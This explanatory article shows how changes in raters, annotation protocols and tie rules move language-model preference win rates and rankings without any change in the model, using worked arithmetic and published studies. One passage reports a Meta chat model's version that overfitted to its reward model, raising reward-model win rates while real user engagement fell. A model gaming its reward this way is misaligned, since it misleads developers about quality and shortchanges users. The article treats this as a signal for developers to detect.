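# How changes in raters and rating procedures move preference win rates when the model has not changed

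## What a preference win rate measures and why its trend can mislead

A preference win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which raters prefer one language model's answer to another's. Developers rely on it to evaluate tasks that have no single correct answer, such as drafting a letter or keeping up a conversation. They measure it again for each new version of a model and treat a rising trend as progress. But the win rate also depends on who the raters are and what instructions they are given, so it can change even when the model does not.

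### From one verdict to a percentage

In a single comparison, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and judges which is better, if either. In *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model from the developer Cohere, raters see the answers in shuffled order, score each from 1 to 5, and then choose one of five options running from "Completion A is much better" through "Tie" to "Completion B is much better". Cohere counts strong and weak preferences alike as wins or losses. It uses about 800 prompts and compares each model with the same reference model. An evaluation round is one batch of comparisons made with one set of raters and one set of instructions.

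Turning the verdicts into a percentage requires a rule for ties. Suppose a model wins four of ten comparisons, ties three and loses three.

| Rule for ties | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A tie counts as a loss | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| A tie counts as half a win | (4 + 1.5) / 10 | 55% |
| Ties drop out | 4 / 7 | 57% |

All of these rules are in use. Cohere counts a tie as half a win. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) drops ties and reports the tie rate separately. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), a study of simulated courtroom questioning, reports both a "strict" rate, which counts only outright wins, and a weighted rate, which gives partial credit for ties and treats disagreement between two annotators as a tie. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule more favourable to the model, counting ties as full wins in its headline figure. Professionals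 compared models' work with that of human experts, and they rated 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, as better than or as good as the expert's. Counting ties as wins gives 70% on the ten invented verdicts.

The half-win rule and the rule that drops ties always agree on which side of 50% a model falls, but dropping ties multiplies its distance from 50% by 1/(1 − t), where t is the share of ties. With 30% ties, a win rate of 55% under the half-win rule becomes 57.1% when ties are dropped. The share of ties varies widely between datasets. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, counted roughly 30–40% in three datasets from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models. The raters for *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, declared a tie in only 4.9% of cases.

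### Bradley–Terry and Elo ratings

When many models meet many opponents, evaluators usually compress the verdicts into one rating per model. The Bradley–Terry model gives each model a strength, θ, and sets the probability that model A beats model B at 1 / (1 + e^(θB − θA)). A fitting procedure then finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Bradley–Terry makes a strong assumption about how preferences fit together. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) points out that if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 77.8% of the time, since the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5). Elo, a system from chess, uses the same curve but updates ratings one comparison at a time. A rating moves by K(y − E), where y is the result (1, ½ or 0), E is the result predicted from the old ratings and K is a constant. *MedArena* (2026),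 a ranking of models by clinicians, sets K at 4, so a win over an equally rated opponent adds two points. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected win rate of about 64% and a lead of 400 to about 91%, according to *The Token Games* (2026). *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) makes explicit that only differences between ratings are meaningful.

Ratings also depend on how ties are counted. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as one win and one loss, which pulls the two models' ratings together. Tang and colleagues dispute the reasoning behind this. In their data, ties were more common on very easy questions, and closeness in rating hardly predicted them. Leaving ties out of the rating updates made their predictions of later outcomes 1–3% more accurate in relative terms. Neither formula, in its standard form, has a term for the rater, so the raters' preferences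 become part of the models' estimated strengths.

### How developers use the trend

Training produces a series of saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and the last is not always the best. Zhang and Ranganath recommend "win rate checkpointing", which means choosing a checkpoint by its win rate, for a family of training methods in which a better score on the training objective does not guarantee answers that raters prefer. Asking people to judge every checkpoint would take too long, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that decides which of two answers is better. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) estimates that over 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation report results only from AlpacaEval, an automatic test that uses an LLM judge. Cohere used a pool of LLM judges to track the win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o through each phase of the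 last stage of training, then had human annotators evaluate the most promising candidates.

Developers also watch the win rate for signs of trouble while they train a model on human feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a Meta model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's team trained reward models, which learn from past human verdicts to predict what raters will prefer, and measured how often these scored a new version above the old one. For version 12, this win rate jumped to 70.7% on prompts from users but fell to 43.7% on internal prompts, and engagement depth dropped by 2.9% in a live test. The team concluded that the model had overfitted to the reward model. The jump therefore reflected a real change in the model, but not a matching improvement for users. The team now treats win rates above 65% as a warning.

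The trend also matters for release decisions. Before the public launch in July 2024, Nie and colleagues relied mainly on offline evaluation, including side-by-side human judgments, and required versions to meet launch thresholds. The human win rate against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7.

Decisions of this kind often rest on small margins. Xu and colleagues compared the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval with Chatbot Arena's human rankings, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.869 across all models but only 0.196 among pairs less than two points apart, a gap about the size of the improvements that recent papers report.

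### What must stay fixed between rounds

Zhang and Ranganath break a win rate into four parts: the prompts, the two sources of answers, and the probability that one answer is preferred to the other for a given prompt. The developer chooses the prompts and the models, but nobody can directly set the probability of preference, which comes from the environment in which the developer collects the judgments. Xu and colleagues describe an automatic evaluator by its prompts, reference model and judge. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, add the type of evaluation and the method of aggregation. All five must stay the same for two rounds to be comparable.

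| Component | What it includes | A change that breaks the series |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The requests that both models answer | Harder coding questions replace easier ones |
| Reference model | The fixed opponent, in one version | A newer opponent takes its place |
| Rater pool | The raters' vendor, recruitment, expertise and turnover | A new vendor supplies the raters |
| Annotation protocol | Guidelines, scale, tie option, time limit, interface, access to sources | The form loses its tie option |
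| Aggregation rule | The treatment of ties and the formula for ratings | Ties stop counting as half-wins |

Some of these changes are deliberate and sensible. Meta updated the prompts for its reward-model win rates from time to time to match what users were asking. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that stronger models could one day replace the human experts as GDPval's baseline, so that the test can always measure further improvement. Such changes keep an evaluation useful, but each one starts a new series of win rates.

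The rater pool and the annotation protocol are easy to confuse because a developer often buys both from the same company. *HREF* treats them separately. Fifty people received its qualification task, and its pool consisted of sixteen native English speakers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Each had at least a bachelor's degree and an approval rating above 99% on Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. Its protocol included written guidelines and a rule that raters saw the instruction and the two models' answers but not the human-written answer. Replacing these raters with schoolteachers would change the pool, while showing them the human-written answer would change the protocol. In automatic evaluation, the judge model and its version replace the pool, and the judge's prompt and output format are part of the protocol.

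### Comparisons within a round and between rounds

Suppose a developer tests model A in January and it wins 48% of comparisons with a reference model. In June, after the developer has switched to another rating vendor, model B wins 53% against the same reference on the same prompts. The five-point gain combines the difference between the models with the effect of the new raters, and the developer can't separate the two from these percentages alone. They could if the June raters had also judged A. If A won 52% with those raters, four of the five points would come from the change of raters and only one from the change of model.

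Two models can therefore be compared directly when the same raters judge both in the same round, because any leniency or haste affects both models. The result still depends on the raters, since a pool that likes long answers will favour the wordier model, but a change of raters cannot have produced the difference. Win rates from different rounds support a comparison of the models only if the judging stayed the same, which requires separate evidence.

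Engineers who test live products have long had to separate a change in the product from a change in its surroundings. *CARE* (2026), a paper on a customer-service agent, warns that a version's absolute results can reflect changes in the software around the model as well as the model itself. Its test split live traffic between the new agent's model and the incumbent, GPT-5.4, during the same weeks, so a seasonal rush or a change in the mix of customers would affect both.

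Meta's figures include both kinds of comparison. The win rate against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% to 46.2% across rounds, assuming each version had its own round, as the development cycle suggests. Meta's annotators also judged each version side by side with its predecessor, and the newer one won between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model allows a rough check of whether the two series agree. If the judging did not change, the rise against GPT-4o implies that version 7 would beat version 3 in about 59% of comparisons. Four steps at the middle of the side-by-side range compound to about 55%, and four at the very top to about 60%. The two series are therefore compatible only if most steps were near the top of the range. Any gap between them could come from sampling error, a failure of the Bradley–Terry assumption or drift in the judging, and the percentages alone are not enough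 to distinguish these causes.

Cohere's before-and-after comparison raises the same question. Between an earlier checkpoint of Command A and the final model, the win rate against GPT-4o rose from 43.2% to 50.4% on general prompts and from 30.0% to 46.8% on code. Each run had 65 annotators on average, and Cohere does not say whether the same people judged both checkpoints. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a single-author preprint, found that switching between crowd workers and experts moved a model's win rate by at most 2.8 points. That is much smaller than Cohere's gains, but larger than the two points considered a typical improvement on AlpacaEval.

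### Why the change of judging stays out of sight

A confound is something that changed at the same time as the model and could itself explain the change in the win rate. Confounds are likely because developers usually hold a rating round to test a new version, so any change in the workforce or the guidelines since the previous round coincides with the change in the model.

Publications report the win rate but much less often the vendor, the version of the guidelines or the version of the judge, so readers can seldom tell whether these have changed. Jha observes that papers normally put the choice of annotators in an appendix and then don't discuss it, and that they rarely report the output format of an LLM judge, which can alter its verdicts. Nie and colleagues refer to "data vendors" without naming them, and mention that the questions they asked annotators "evolved" during development in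 response to user feedback, new features and observed failures. They kept two core questions constant, on false refusals and on formulaic replies, but neither asks which of two answers is better. OpenAI describes its graders for GDPval with unusual care, reporting that they came from the relevant occupations and that each comparison took over an hour on average. However, it thanks its "vendor partners" without naming them, so an outsider could not tell whether the same firms had supplied the graders for a later round.

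Released data may not help either. Jha could not compare groups of annotators in HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, because the files contain only combined scores, with no record of which annotator gave which rating.

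## The arithmetic of a shift without a model change

A published win rate is an average over all the verdicts in a round, and it can change for reasons the final figure doesn't show. The mix of raters can change, the share of careless verdicts can change, or the raters can start to value different qualities in an answer. Through simple arithmetic, each of these can raise or lower a model's win rate even when its answers are the same as before. The worked examples below use invented numbers except where they name a source.

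### A different mix of raters

Suppose that the raters are either crowd workers or subject experts, and that each group prefers the model at its own rate. The total win rate is the average of the two group rates, with each group counting in proportion to its share of the verdicts:

W = s × w(crowd) + (1 − s) × w(experts)

Here s is the share of verdicts from crowd workers. Crowd workers prefer the old model to the reference model 62% of the time, and experts do so 48% of the time. Both groups consider the new model slightly worse than the old one.

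| | Crowd workers | Experts | Total with 30% crowd | Total with 80% crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 62% | 48% | 52.2% | 59.2% |
| New model | 60% | 45% | 49.5% | 57.0% |

If the developer moves from 30% crowd workers to 80%, the old model's win rate rises from 52.2% to 59.2% with no change in any answer or in any rater's opinion. On the Elo scale, its lead over the reference model grows from about 15 points to about 65, a gain of about 49. With two groups, the shift equals the change in the share multiplied by the gap between the groups, here 0.5 × 14 = 7 points. Replacing all the raters therefore has no effect if the old and new raters agree on average. The 14-point gap in this example is wide. With a gap of 2.8 points, the largest that Jha measured, the same change in the mix would add only 1.4 points.

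A change in the mix of raters can also reverse the direction of a trend. If the developer releases the new model in the same month as it hires more crowd workers, the win rate rises from 52.2% to 57.0%, although both groups like the new model less than the old one. Any crowd share above 48% in the second round would hide the decline.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) explains it with a medical treatment that improves survival for men and for women and yet has a lower survival rate overall. This can happen because the overall rate depends on the ratio of men to women among the patients, which can differ between treatments. It seems impossible to people who picture the overall rate as a plain average of the two group rates. *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) found the paradox in data that form a sequence, as win rates do in a trend. On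 the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, answers written later in a session seemed more likely to be accepted as the best answer, but among sessions of equal length, the chance of acceptance fell as the session went on. Later answers come disproportionately from long sessions, whose answers are accepted more often in general, and this changing mix of sessions outweighed the decline within them.

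*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to raters whose judgment may change under strain, for instance after long exposure to distressing material. If a fraction f of the verdicts come from raters in that state, and the state changes the probability of preferring an answer by δ, the overall win rate moves by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 points, it shifts by 3 points. More data tends to average out ordinary disagreement, but it does not remove this shift, which pushes in one direction. The paper proposes this as a hypothesis with illustrative values, and its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation. If the hypothesis is right, the mix of judgments could change even when a developer keeps the same raters.

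### A different share of careless verdicts

Some verdicts carry no information about the answers, because the rater was tired, lacked the knowledge to choose, or wanted to finish quickly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model this behaviour with a coin. A rater judges a comparison carefully with some fixed probability and otherwise picks an answer at random. If e is the share of random verdicts and p is the win rate that careful raters would produce, then

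observed win rate = (1 − e)p + e/2

| Win rate with careful raters | Observed at e = 0.20 | Observed at e = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 34% | 31% |

Subtracting one half from both sides shows that the observed distance from 50% equals the true distance multiplied by (1 − e). Careless verdicts therefore pull every win rate towards 50%. If a developer switches to a more conscientious vendor, the win rate of a model that beats the reference model will rise, and that of a model that trails it will fall. The fall could easily mislead a team that has just paid for better raters. Carelessness can also hide progress. If a model's true win rate improves from 70% to 73% while e rises from 0.05 to 0.20, its observed win rate falls from 69.0% to 68.4%.

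The formula also covers raters who aren't literally guessing. A rater who always clicks the left-hand answer has the same effect, provided the software shuffles the order. So does a rater who always declares a tie, if ties count as half a win. If ties count as losses, that rater would pull the win rate towards zero, and if they count as wins, towards 100%.

The size of e in practice is hard to know. Liu and colleagues cite reports that preference noise exceeds 20% in many datasets. If noise means verdicts that differ from a careful rater's, random choice alone would need e = 0.4 to produce 20% noise, because a random choice matches the careful rater's half the time. Some of the noise is probably honest disagreement, which is difficult to separate from random choice, as Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) show in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*. They recruited four computer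 science students who cared about the task, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. Even these raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on most aspects of answers to open-ended questions, so low agreement is poor evidence of carelessness.

Zhao and colleagues also simulated the effect of careless voting on a leaderboard. They took about 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, treated them as correct, and replaced 10% with random labels. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five places and one stayed where it was. The changes in rank were probably due to chance, since the formula shrinks every model's distance from 50% by the same factor and so preserves their order. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the data, so which votes were randomized could matter a good deal to models with close ratings.

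### Different weights on accuracy, length and style

Careful raters can also disagree because they care about different things, or because they can't see the same things. A common way to describe this is to extend the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B becomes

P(A preferred) = σ(a × Δaccuracy + l × Δlength + t × Δstyle)

where each Δ is A's score on that quality minus B's, the weights a, l and t belong to the rater, and σ is the Bradley–Terry curve, which turns the sum into a probability.

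Suppose an answer is one unit less accurate than the reference model's answer, one unit longer and half a unit better in style. Two raters both give length a weight of 0.5 and style a weight of 0.4, so length and style add 0.7 in the answer's favour for each of them. They differ only in the weight they give accuracy. An expert who can spot the errors has a weight of 1.5, which brings the sum to −0.8 and the probability of preferring the answer to 31%. A rater who can't check the facts has, in effect, a weight of zero, so the sum stays at 0.7 and the probability is 67%. This rater may value accuracy as much as the expert does and have no particular liking for long answers, but can compare the answers only on length and style.

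The effect of changing raters depends on the model. An answer that is one unit more accurate than the reference, one unit shorter and half a unit plainer in style would win 69% of the time with the expert and 33% with the rater who can't check facts. Replacing experts with such raters would lower this model's win rate by 36 points and raise the other model's by the same amount. A developer therefore can't measure a new rater pool's effect on one model and subtract it from the other models' win rates.

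Several studies suggest that raters give accuracy less weight than one might hope. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) asked annotators to mark ten types of error and compared the marks with overall quality scores. Refusing to answer affected the overall score most, and factual errors and inconsistencies affected it much less. The annotators also had trouble judging accuracy separately from other qualities. They reported more factual errors in answers written for a different prompt, although being off topic does not make a statement false. *Style Over Substance* (2023) found that crowd workers checked facts poorly and that every kind of judge favoured longer texts, though experts did so least. With GPT-4 as the judge, answers with several minor factual errors received an Elo rating of 1206 and correct but short answers received 1096, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about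 65% for the answers with errors. According to the 2025 version of *Style Over Substance*, judging each quality separately did not significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations. That result fits the formula, because a separate question about accuracy does not help a rater who cannot check it.

Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, already uses the weighted model. It adds differences in answer length and in the number of headers and lists to its Bradley–Terry regression. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later analysis that also covers tone and emoji, reports a weight of 0.238 on length and 0.029 on headers. An answer one unit longer on the regression's normalised scale would therefore win about 56% of the time against an otherwise equal answer. These weights are averages over everyone who voted, so they could change with a different group of voters. The regression also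 has no term for accuracy, which would require someone to check every answer, so voters' attention to accuracy remains part of each model's estimated strength.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) recommends reporting how different types of rater weigh different qualities, rather than reporting a single win rate. It argues that when raters agree little more than they would by chance, as they may on creative writing, the majority verdict depends heavily on who took part.

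### Why a fixed reference model does not cancel the shift

Comparing every new model with the same reference model doesn't remove all of the raters' influence, but it does protect against differences in severity. A harsh rater who marks every answer down by the same amount will still prefer the same one.

The other changes affect the comparison itself. In the mixture example, the 62% and the 48% are already win rates against the same reference model, and the two groups disagree about how the model compares with it. Random verdicts shrink the measured gap between the model and the reference. In the weighted model, anything a rater adds to both answers cancels, but the differences between the answers remain, and the weights multiply them. The weights would stop mattering only if the model and the reference were equal in accuracy, length and style, and then the win rate would be 50% with any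 raters.

Fixing the reference model's rating does not solve the problem either. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so Chatbot Arena assigns Mixtral 8x7B a rating of 1,114 and places the other models relative to it, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. This keeps the published scale from drifting as a whole, but it does not hold constant the distances between Mixtral and the other models, which a change of raters alters.

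### Why two totals cannot separate the model from the raters

In the mixture example, the developer sees only two of the four totals in the table: 52.2% for the old model with the old mix of raters, and 57.0% for the new model with the new mix. The new raters would have moved the old model from 52.2% to 59.2%, a gain of 7.0 points, and the new model scores 2.2 points lower than the old one with those raters. But the developer knows only that the two effects add up to 4.8 points. A gain of 4.8 points from the model and no effect from the raters would fit the data just as well, as would a gain of 10 from the model and a loss of 5.2 from the raters, or any other pair with the same sum.

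This is an identification problem, meaning that no amount of this data would settle the question. A million verdicts per round would give very precise estimates of the two totals but no information about the other two cells of the table. Only an extra comparison could fill them in.

The new model is 2.7 points worse than its predecessor with the old mix of raters and 2.2 points worse with the new mix. So even when all four totals are known, the size of the model's change depends on which raters the developer cares about.

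Election researchers met the same problem in polls. *The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, describes two Pew Research Center surveys from around the first presidential debate of 2012. In September Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by 51% to 42%, and in October the two were level at 46%. Commentators concluded that the debate had won Romney many voters, but the share of respondents who remembered voting for Obama in 2008 had also fallen, from 47% to 42%, and the share who remembered voting for John McCain had risen from 32% to 37%. The debate may have changed people's intentions and even their memories, or more Republicans may have answered the October survey. Gelman and colleagues conclude that data of this kind, from surveys of different people, can't distinguish the two explanations.

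The study used a panel, which questions the same people repeatedly, to distinguish changes in opinion from changes in who took part. The panel, on the Xbox gaming platform, included 83,283 people who had responded at least once before the debate. It showed that most of the apparent swing came from changes in who took part. *Don't believe the bounce* (2016), which discusses the same study, attributes two-thirds of the swings to such changes. Fewer than 2% of respondents changed their preference in the final month.

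Recording each rater's group partly protects a developer from misreading such a shift. In the example, separate figures for crowd workers and experts would reveal the decline, since both fall. But this works only if the crowd workers in the second round judge like those in the first. If they don't, a fall from 62% to 60% among crowd workers could come from the model or from the raters, just as a change in the total could. The groups must also capture the differences that affect judgments. In the Xbox study, adjusting for age, sex, race and education left the false swing in place, and it largely disappeared only when the researchers also adjusted for party, ideology and past vote. For raters, the equivalent might be their ability to check facts or their taste for long answers, and a vendor's staff list is unlikely to include either.

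### What the usual confidence interval leaves out

Developers often report a win rate with a 95% confidence interval. The standard formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the win rate and n is the number of verdicts. For 800 verdicts and a win rate near 50%, the margin is about 3.5 percentage points either way. This margin covers the variation expected if the developer collected another 800 verdicts in the same way from the same population of raters, but not the added variation if another vendor supplied the raters.

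Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, measured how much an interval of this kind can miss. They compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 American state-level elections with the results. The typical error was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what most of the reported margins implied. Intervals that should have contained the result 95% of the time did so for 73% of polls in Senate races and 88% in presidential ones. Their model of a poll's variance has two parts:

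variance = p(1 − p)/n + τ²

The first part is sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. The second, τ², covers differences in method between polls and does not shrink with more respondents. The model also includes an error of about 2 points on average that all polls of one election share, so averaging many polls would not have removed it.

The same formula applies to rating rounds if τ stands for the variation between rater pools. In Jha's comparison of crowd workers and experts, the shift from one pool to the other had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, which gives a rough idea of the size of τ. If two rounds use different pools, the uncertainty about the change in the win rate grows as follows.

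| Verdicts per round | Margin for the change, sampling error only | Margin with a pool shift of 1.9 points |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | ±4.9 points | ±6.2 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±4.0 points |

The change of raters makes the margin moderately wider with 800 verdicts and almost triples it with 10,000, so an interval that ignores this change is most misleading for the developer who collected the most verdicts. The table is an illustration, not a correction that applies elsewhere, because the 1.9-point figure comes from six models and one pair of pools.

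The comparison with polls has limits. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) reanalysed presidential and Senate polls and found that earlier estimates of bias and excess variance were too large. *Survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026) accepts a reader's objection that the factor of two does not apply to all surveys. Small surveys that draw people carefully at random tend to have smaller total errors than very large ones that take whoever is available. The objection gives developers little reason to expect smaller errors, because rater pools are made up of people a vendor could recruit, not random samples of any population. Rating rounds also have no equivalent of an election result, so nobody can check afterwards how far a win rate was from the truth.

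The standard formula makes another assumption that rating rounds break, which is that every verdict is independent. One person who gives fifty verdicts brings the same tastes and the same blind spots to all of them. If that person likes long answers, the fifty verdicts will lean the same way, and they contain less information than single verdicts from fifty people. The Kish design effect, a standard correction from survey research, expresses the loss:

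D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of verdicts per rater, and ρ measures how alike one rater's verdicts are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Dividing the number of verdicts by D gives the number of independent verdicts that would be equally informative. Cohere's tests used about 800 prompts and 65 annotators, or roughly 12 verdicts per annotator if every prompt received one verdict. With ρ at 0.1, D would be about 2.1, the 800 verdicts would be as informative as about 375 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from 3.5 to about 5.1 points.

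Raters who share a workplace can also resemble one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same formula to teams of 200 people, with one verdict per person and a correlation ρ of 0.1, and find that 1,000 raters give only as much precision as about 48 independent ones. They note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among people who compare model answers. In their calculation, similarity between raters makes the win rate less precise but does not change the size of a systematic shift.

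*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a method for calculating the standard error without guessing ρ. The paper applies it to test questions that come in related groups, but the mathematics is the same when each group is one rater's verdicts. The method adds a term to the ordinary standard error for every pair of verdicts in the same group. The term is positive when both verdicts fall on the same side of the average and negative when they fall on opposite sides. If each rater's verdicts are unrelated to one another, the terms roughly cancel and the interval is about the same as the usual one. If each rater's verdicts are all identical, each rater counts as a single observation. Verdicts from different raters on the same prompt are also related, so when several people judge each prompt, the calculation has to account for grouping by both prompt and rater.

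Small errors in these margins matter most when models are close. In a Chatbot Arena dataset, Huang and colleagues found that removing the 9 most influential of 39,716 votes changed the top model. The leader had won about 55% of its direct comparisons with the runner-up. A new pool of raters could easily change far more than nine votes, though not exactly those nine. Clustered standard errors do not account for the effect of changing the pool, because they estimate the variation among the raters who took part, and a developer with a single pool has no data to estimate τ.

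## Experiments in which different people judge the same answers

To measure the effect of changing raters, researchers need two groups of people to judge the same answers. Few public datasets make this possible. Besides HelpSteer2, Jha ruled out PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and language models, because only one person takes part in each conversation, so no two people rate the same answers. The most direct evidence comes from Jha's reanalysis of two datasets that include every rater's verdict.

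### Crowd workers and experts on MultiPref

The larger dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. According to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), all 189 annotators in both groups came from Prolific, and the dataset's creators used education to determine who counted as an expert.

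Each comparison had only two experts, so there was no expert majority on the 50.1% of comparisons where they disagreed. Jha's main analysis avoids this problem by keeping only the 2,885 comparisons (27.6%) on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these. On 9.2%, or about 265 comparisons, the experts chose one answer and the crowd workers chose the other. On the other 14.4%, one pool declared a tie and the other chose a winner.

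Jha considers 9.2% a lower bound, because comparisons on which both pools are unanimous are probably easier. But the figure for the whole dataset depends heavily on the rule for counting split pools. In the table below, "A over B over tie" means that a pool with one vote for answer A and one vote for a tie counts as preferring A.

| Rule for a split pool | Pools give different verdicts | Pools name opposite winners | Models that change rank |
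|---|---|---|---|
| A over B over tie (used for Jha's ranking) | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Always a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| B over tie over A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A over tie over B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| No rule, unanimous pools only | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |

The 2.5% and 9.2% figures describe practically the same comparisons, divided by different totals. If every split pool counts as a tie, the two pools can pick opposite winners only where both are unanimous, and 265 comparisons are 9.2% of 2,885 but 2.5% of 10,461. The 29.8% figure comes from a rule that assigns a winner to every split pool. A claim that experts and crowd workers contradict each other on some percentage of answers therefore means little unless it includes the rule for split pools.

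The rule "A over tie over B" changed the rank of four of the six models, while the reverse rule, "B over tie over A", changed none. Jha attributes this to a skew in the dataset, which favours answer B by 1.78 to 1. Presumably some models also appeared as answer B more often than others, since a rule based on position would otherwise affect all models equally. A developer who changed the rule between two rounds could therefore change the ranking even with the same raters.

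It is also unclear how much of the 9.2% comes from expertise. A second pair of experts would sometimes contradict the first, and Jha does not report how often. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences among the four annotators in about 39% of MultiPref's comparisons. When they classified a sample of these by hand, disagreement about the right length played a part in 38% and errors in the answers in only 14%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from personal taste, which varies within each pool as well as between the pools. With a rule to settle split pools, the two pools' verdicts differed about as often on comparisons between the most widely separated models (51.4%) as on those between the most closely matched (48.1%).

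The second dataset, MT-Bench, has no crowd workers, but both the benchmark's authors and experts they recruited, mostly graduate students, judged its answers (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023). Of the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the groups gave different verdicts on 30.5% and named opposite winners on 8.5%. The 8.5% is only about 21 comparisons, but it suggests that two well-qualified groups can disagree about as often as experts and crowd workers do.

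### The effect on win rates and rankings

On both datasets, the two pools ranked the six models in the same order. A model that loses some comparisons when crowd workers replace experts usually gains others, so reversed verdicts largely cancel out. The identical rankings are weaker evidence than they seem, because six models form only fifteen pairs and Jha's confidence intervals are wide enough to include one swapped pair on MultiPref and two on MT-Bench.

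Replacing MultiPref's experts with its crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Each win rate is an average over comparisons with the other five models. The shift against a single reference model can be larger, because the new raters may also judge the reference differently. If the shifts are additive and every pair of models was compared equally often, the win rate of the model that gained the most against the one that lost the most would rise by about 4 points.

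Some of this movement is due to chance. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, and under the rule Jha used for the ranking, almost 30% of the verdicts reverse between the pools. Even if neither pool favoured any model, random reversals would shift the win rates with a standard deviation of about 1 point. That leaves about 1.6 points for real differences between the pools. Each annotator judged about 225 comparisons, so the tastes of a few people could account for part of that difference.

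Jha then asks whether a longer ranking would keep its order. Two neighbouring models swap places if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between their win rates, and that difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. One pair in the actual ranking was only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping, though it did not. A gap of 4.3 points would reduce the chance to 5%. By the same formula, a two-point lead, typical of recent gains on AlpacaEval, has a 22% chance of reversing when the pool changes.

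The best and worst of the six models are 20.1 points apart, so ten models spread evenly over that range would be about 2.2 points apart. At that distance, each neighbouring pair has about a 19.5% chance of swapping places. The chance that none of the nine pairs swaps is 0.805⁹, or 0.14, so the chance of at least one swap is 0.86. With twenty models, it is 0.9997.

This extrapolation assumes that the shifts are normally distributed and independent across models, and that other models would shift about as much as these six. It also assumes even spacing, which Jha considers cautious because models on real leaderboards bunch together. As a check, Jha compares the formula's result for six models, 28.1%, with the 28.2% from repeatedly resampling the MultiPref comparisons. The match supports the formula less than it seems to, because the formula's figure assumes equal gaps of 4.0 points, while the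 resampling used the real, uneven gaps. With the real gaps, the formula gives about 60%.

The standard deviation is also uncertain because it is estimated from only six values. Its 95% interval would run from about 1.2 to 4.7 points. At 1.2 points, the probability that a new pool of raters would change the order of a ten-model ranking falls from 0.86 to 0.59, so a change is still more likely than not. It might be only a single swap between two models of nearly equal strength.

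### Larger gaps between experts and other readers

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper about the voting website, compares how often experts agreed with each other and with ordinary visitors. Two experts judged contests that visitors had already voted on, each between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model. When the weaker model was Llama-2-13b, the experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time but with the visitors only 72.8% and 77.8% of the time. When it was GPT-3.5-Turbo, they agreed with each other 79.4% of the time and with the visitors 73.8% and 83.1%, so one expert agreed with the visitors more often than with the other expert. The difference between experts and visitors is clear for Llama-2-13b but barely visible for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The paper attributes it mostly to visitors' mistakes and to factual errors they overlooked.

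The gap is much larger for creative writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had language models and expert writers imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. They asked 28 readers trained in Master of Fine Arts programmes and 516 college-educated general readers to compare the passages without knowing their source. On writing quality, the trained readers preferred the human passages and the general readers preferred the AI passages. The paper reports odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, which correspond to AI win rates of about 27% and 57%. Replacing one group with the other would therefore move the win rate by about 30 points and reverse the result.

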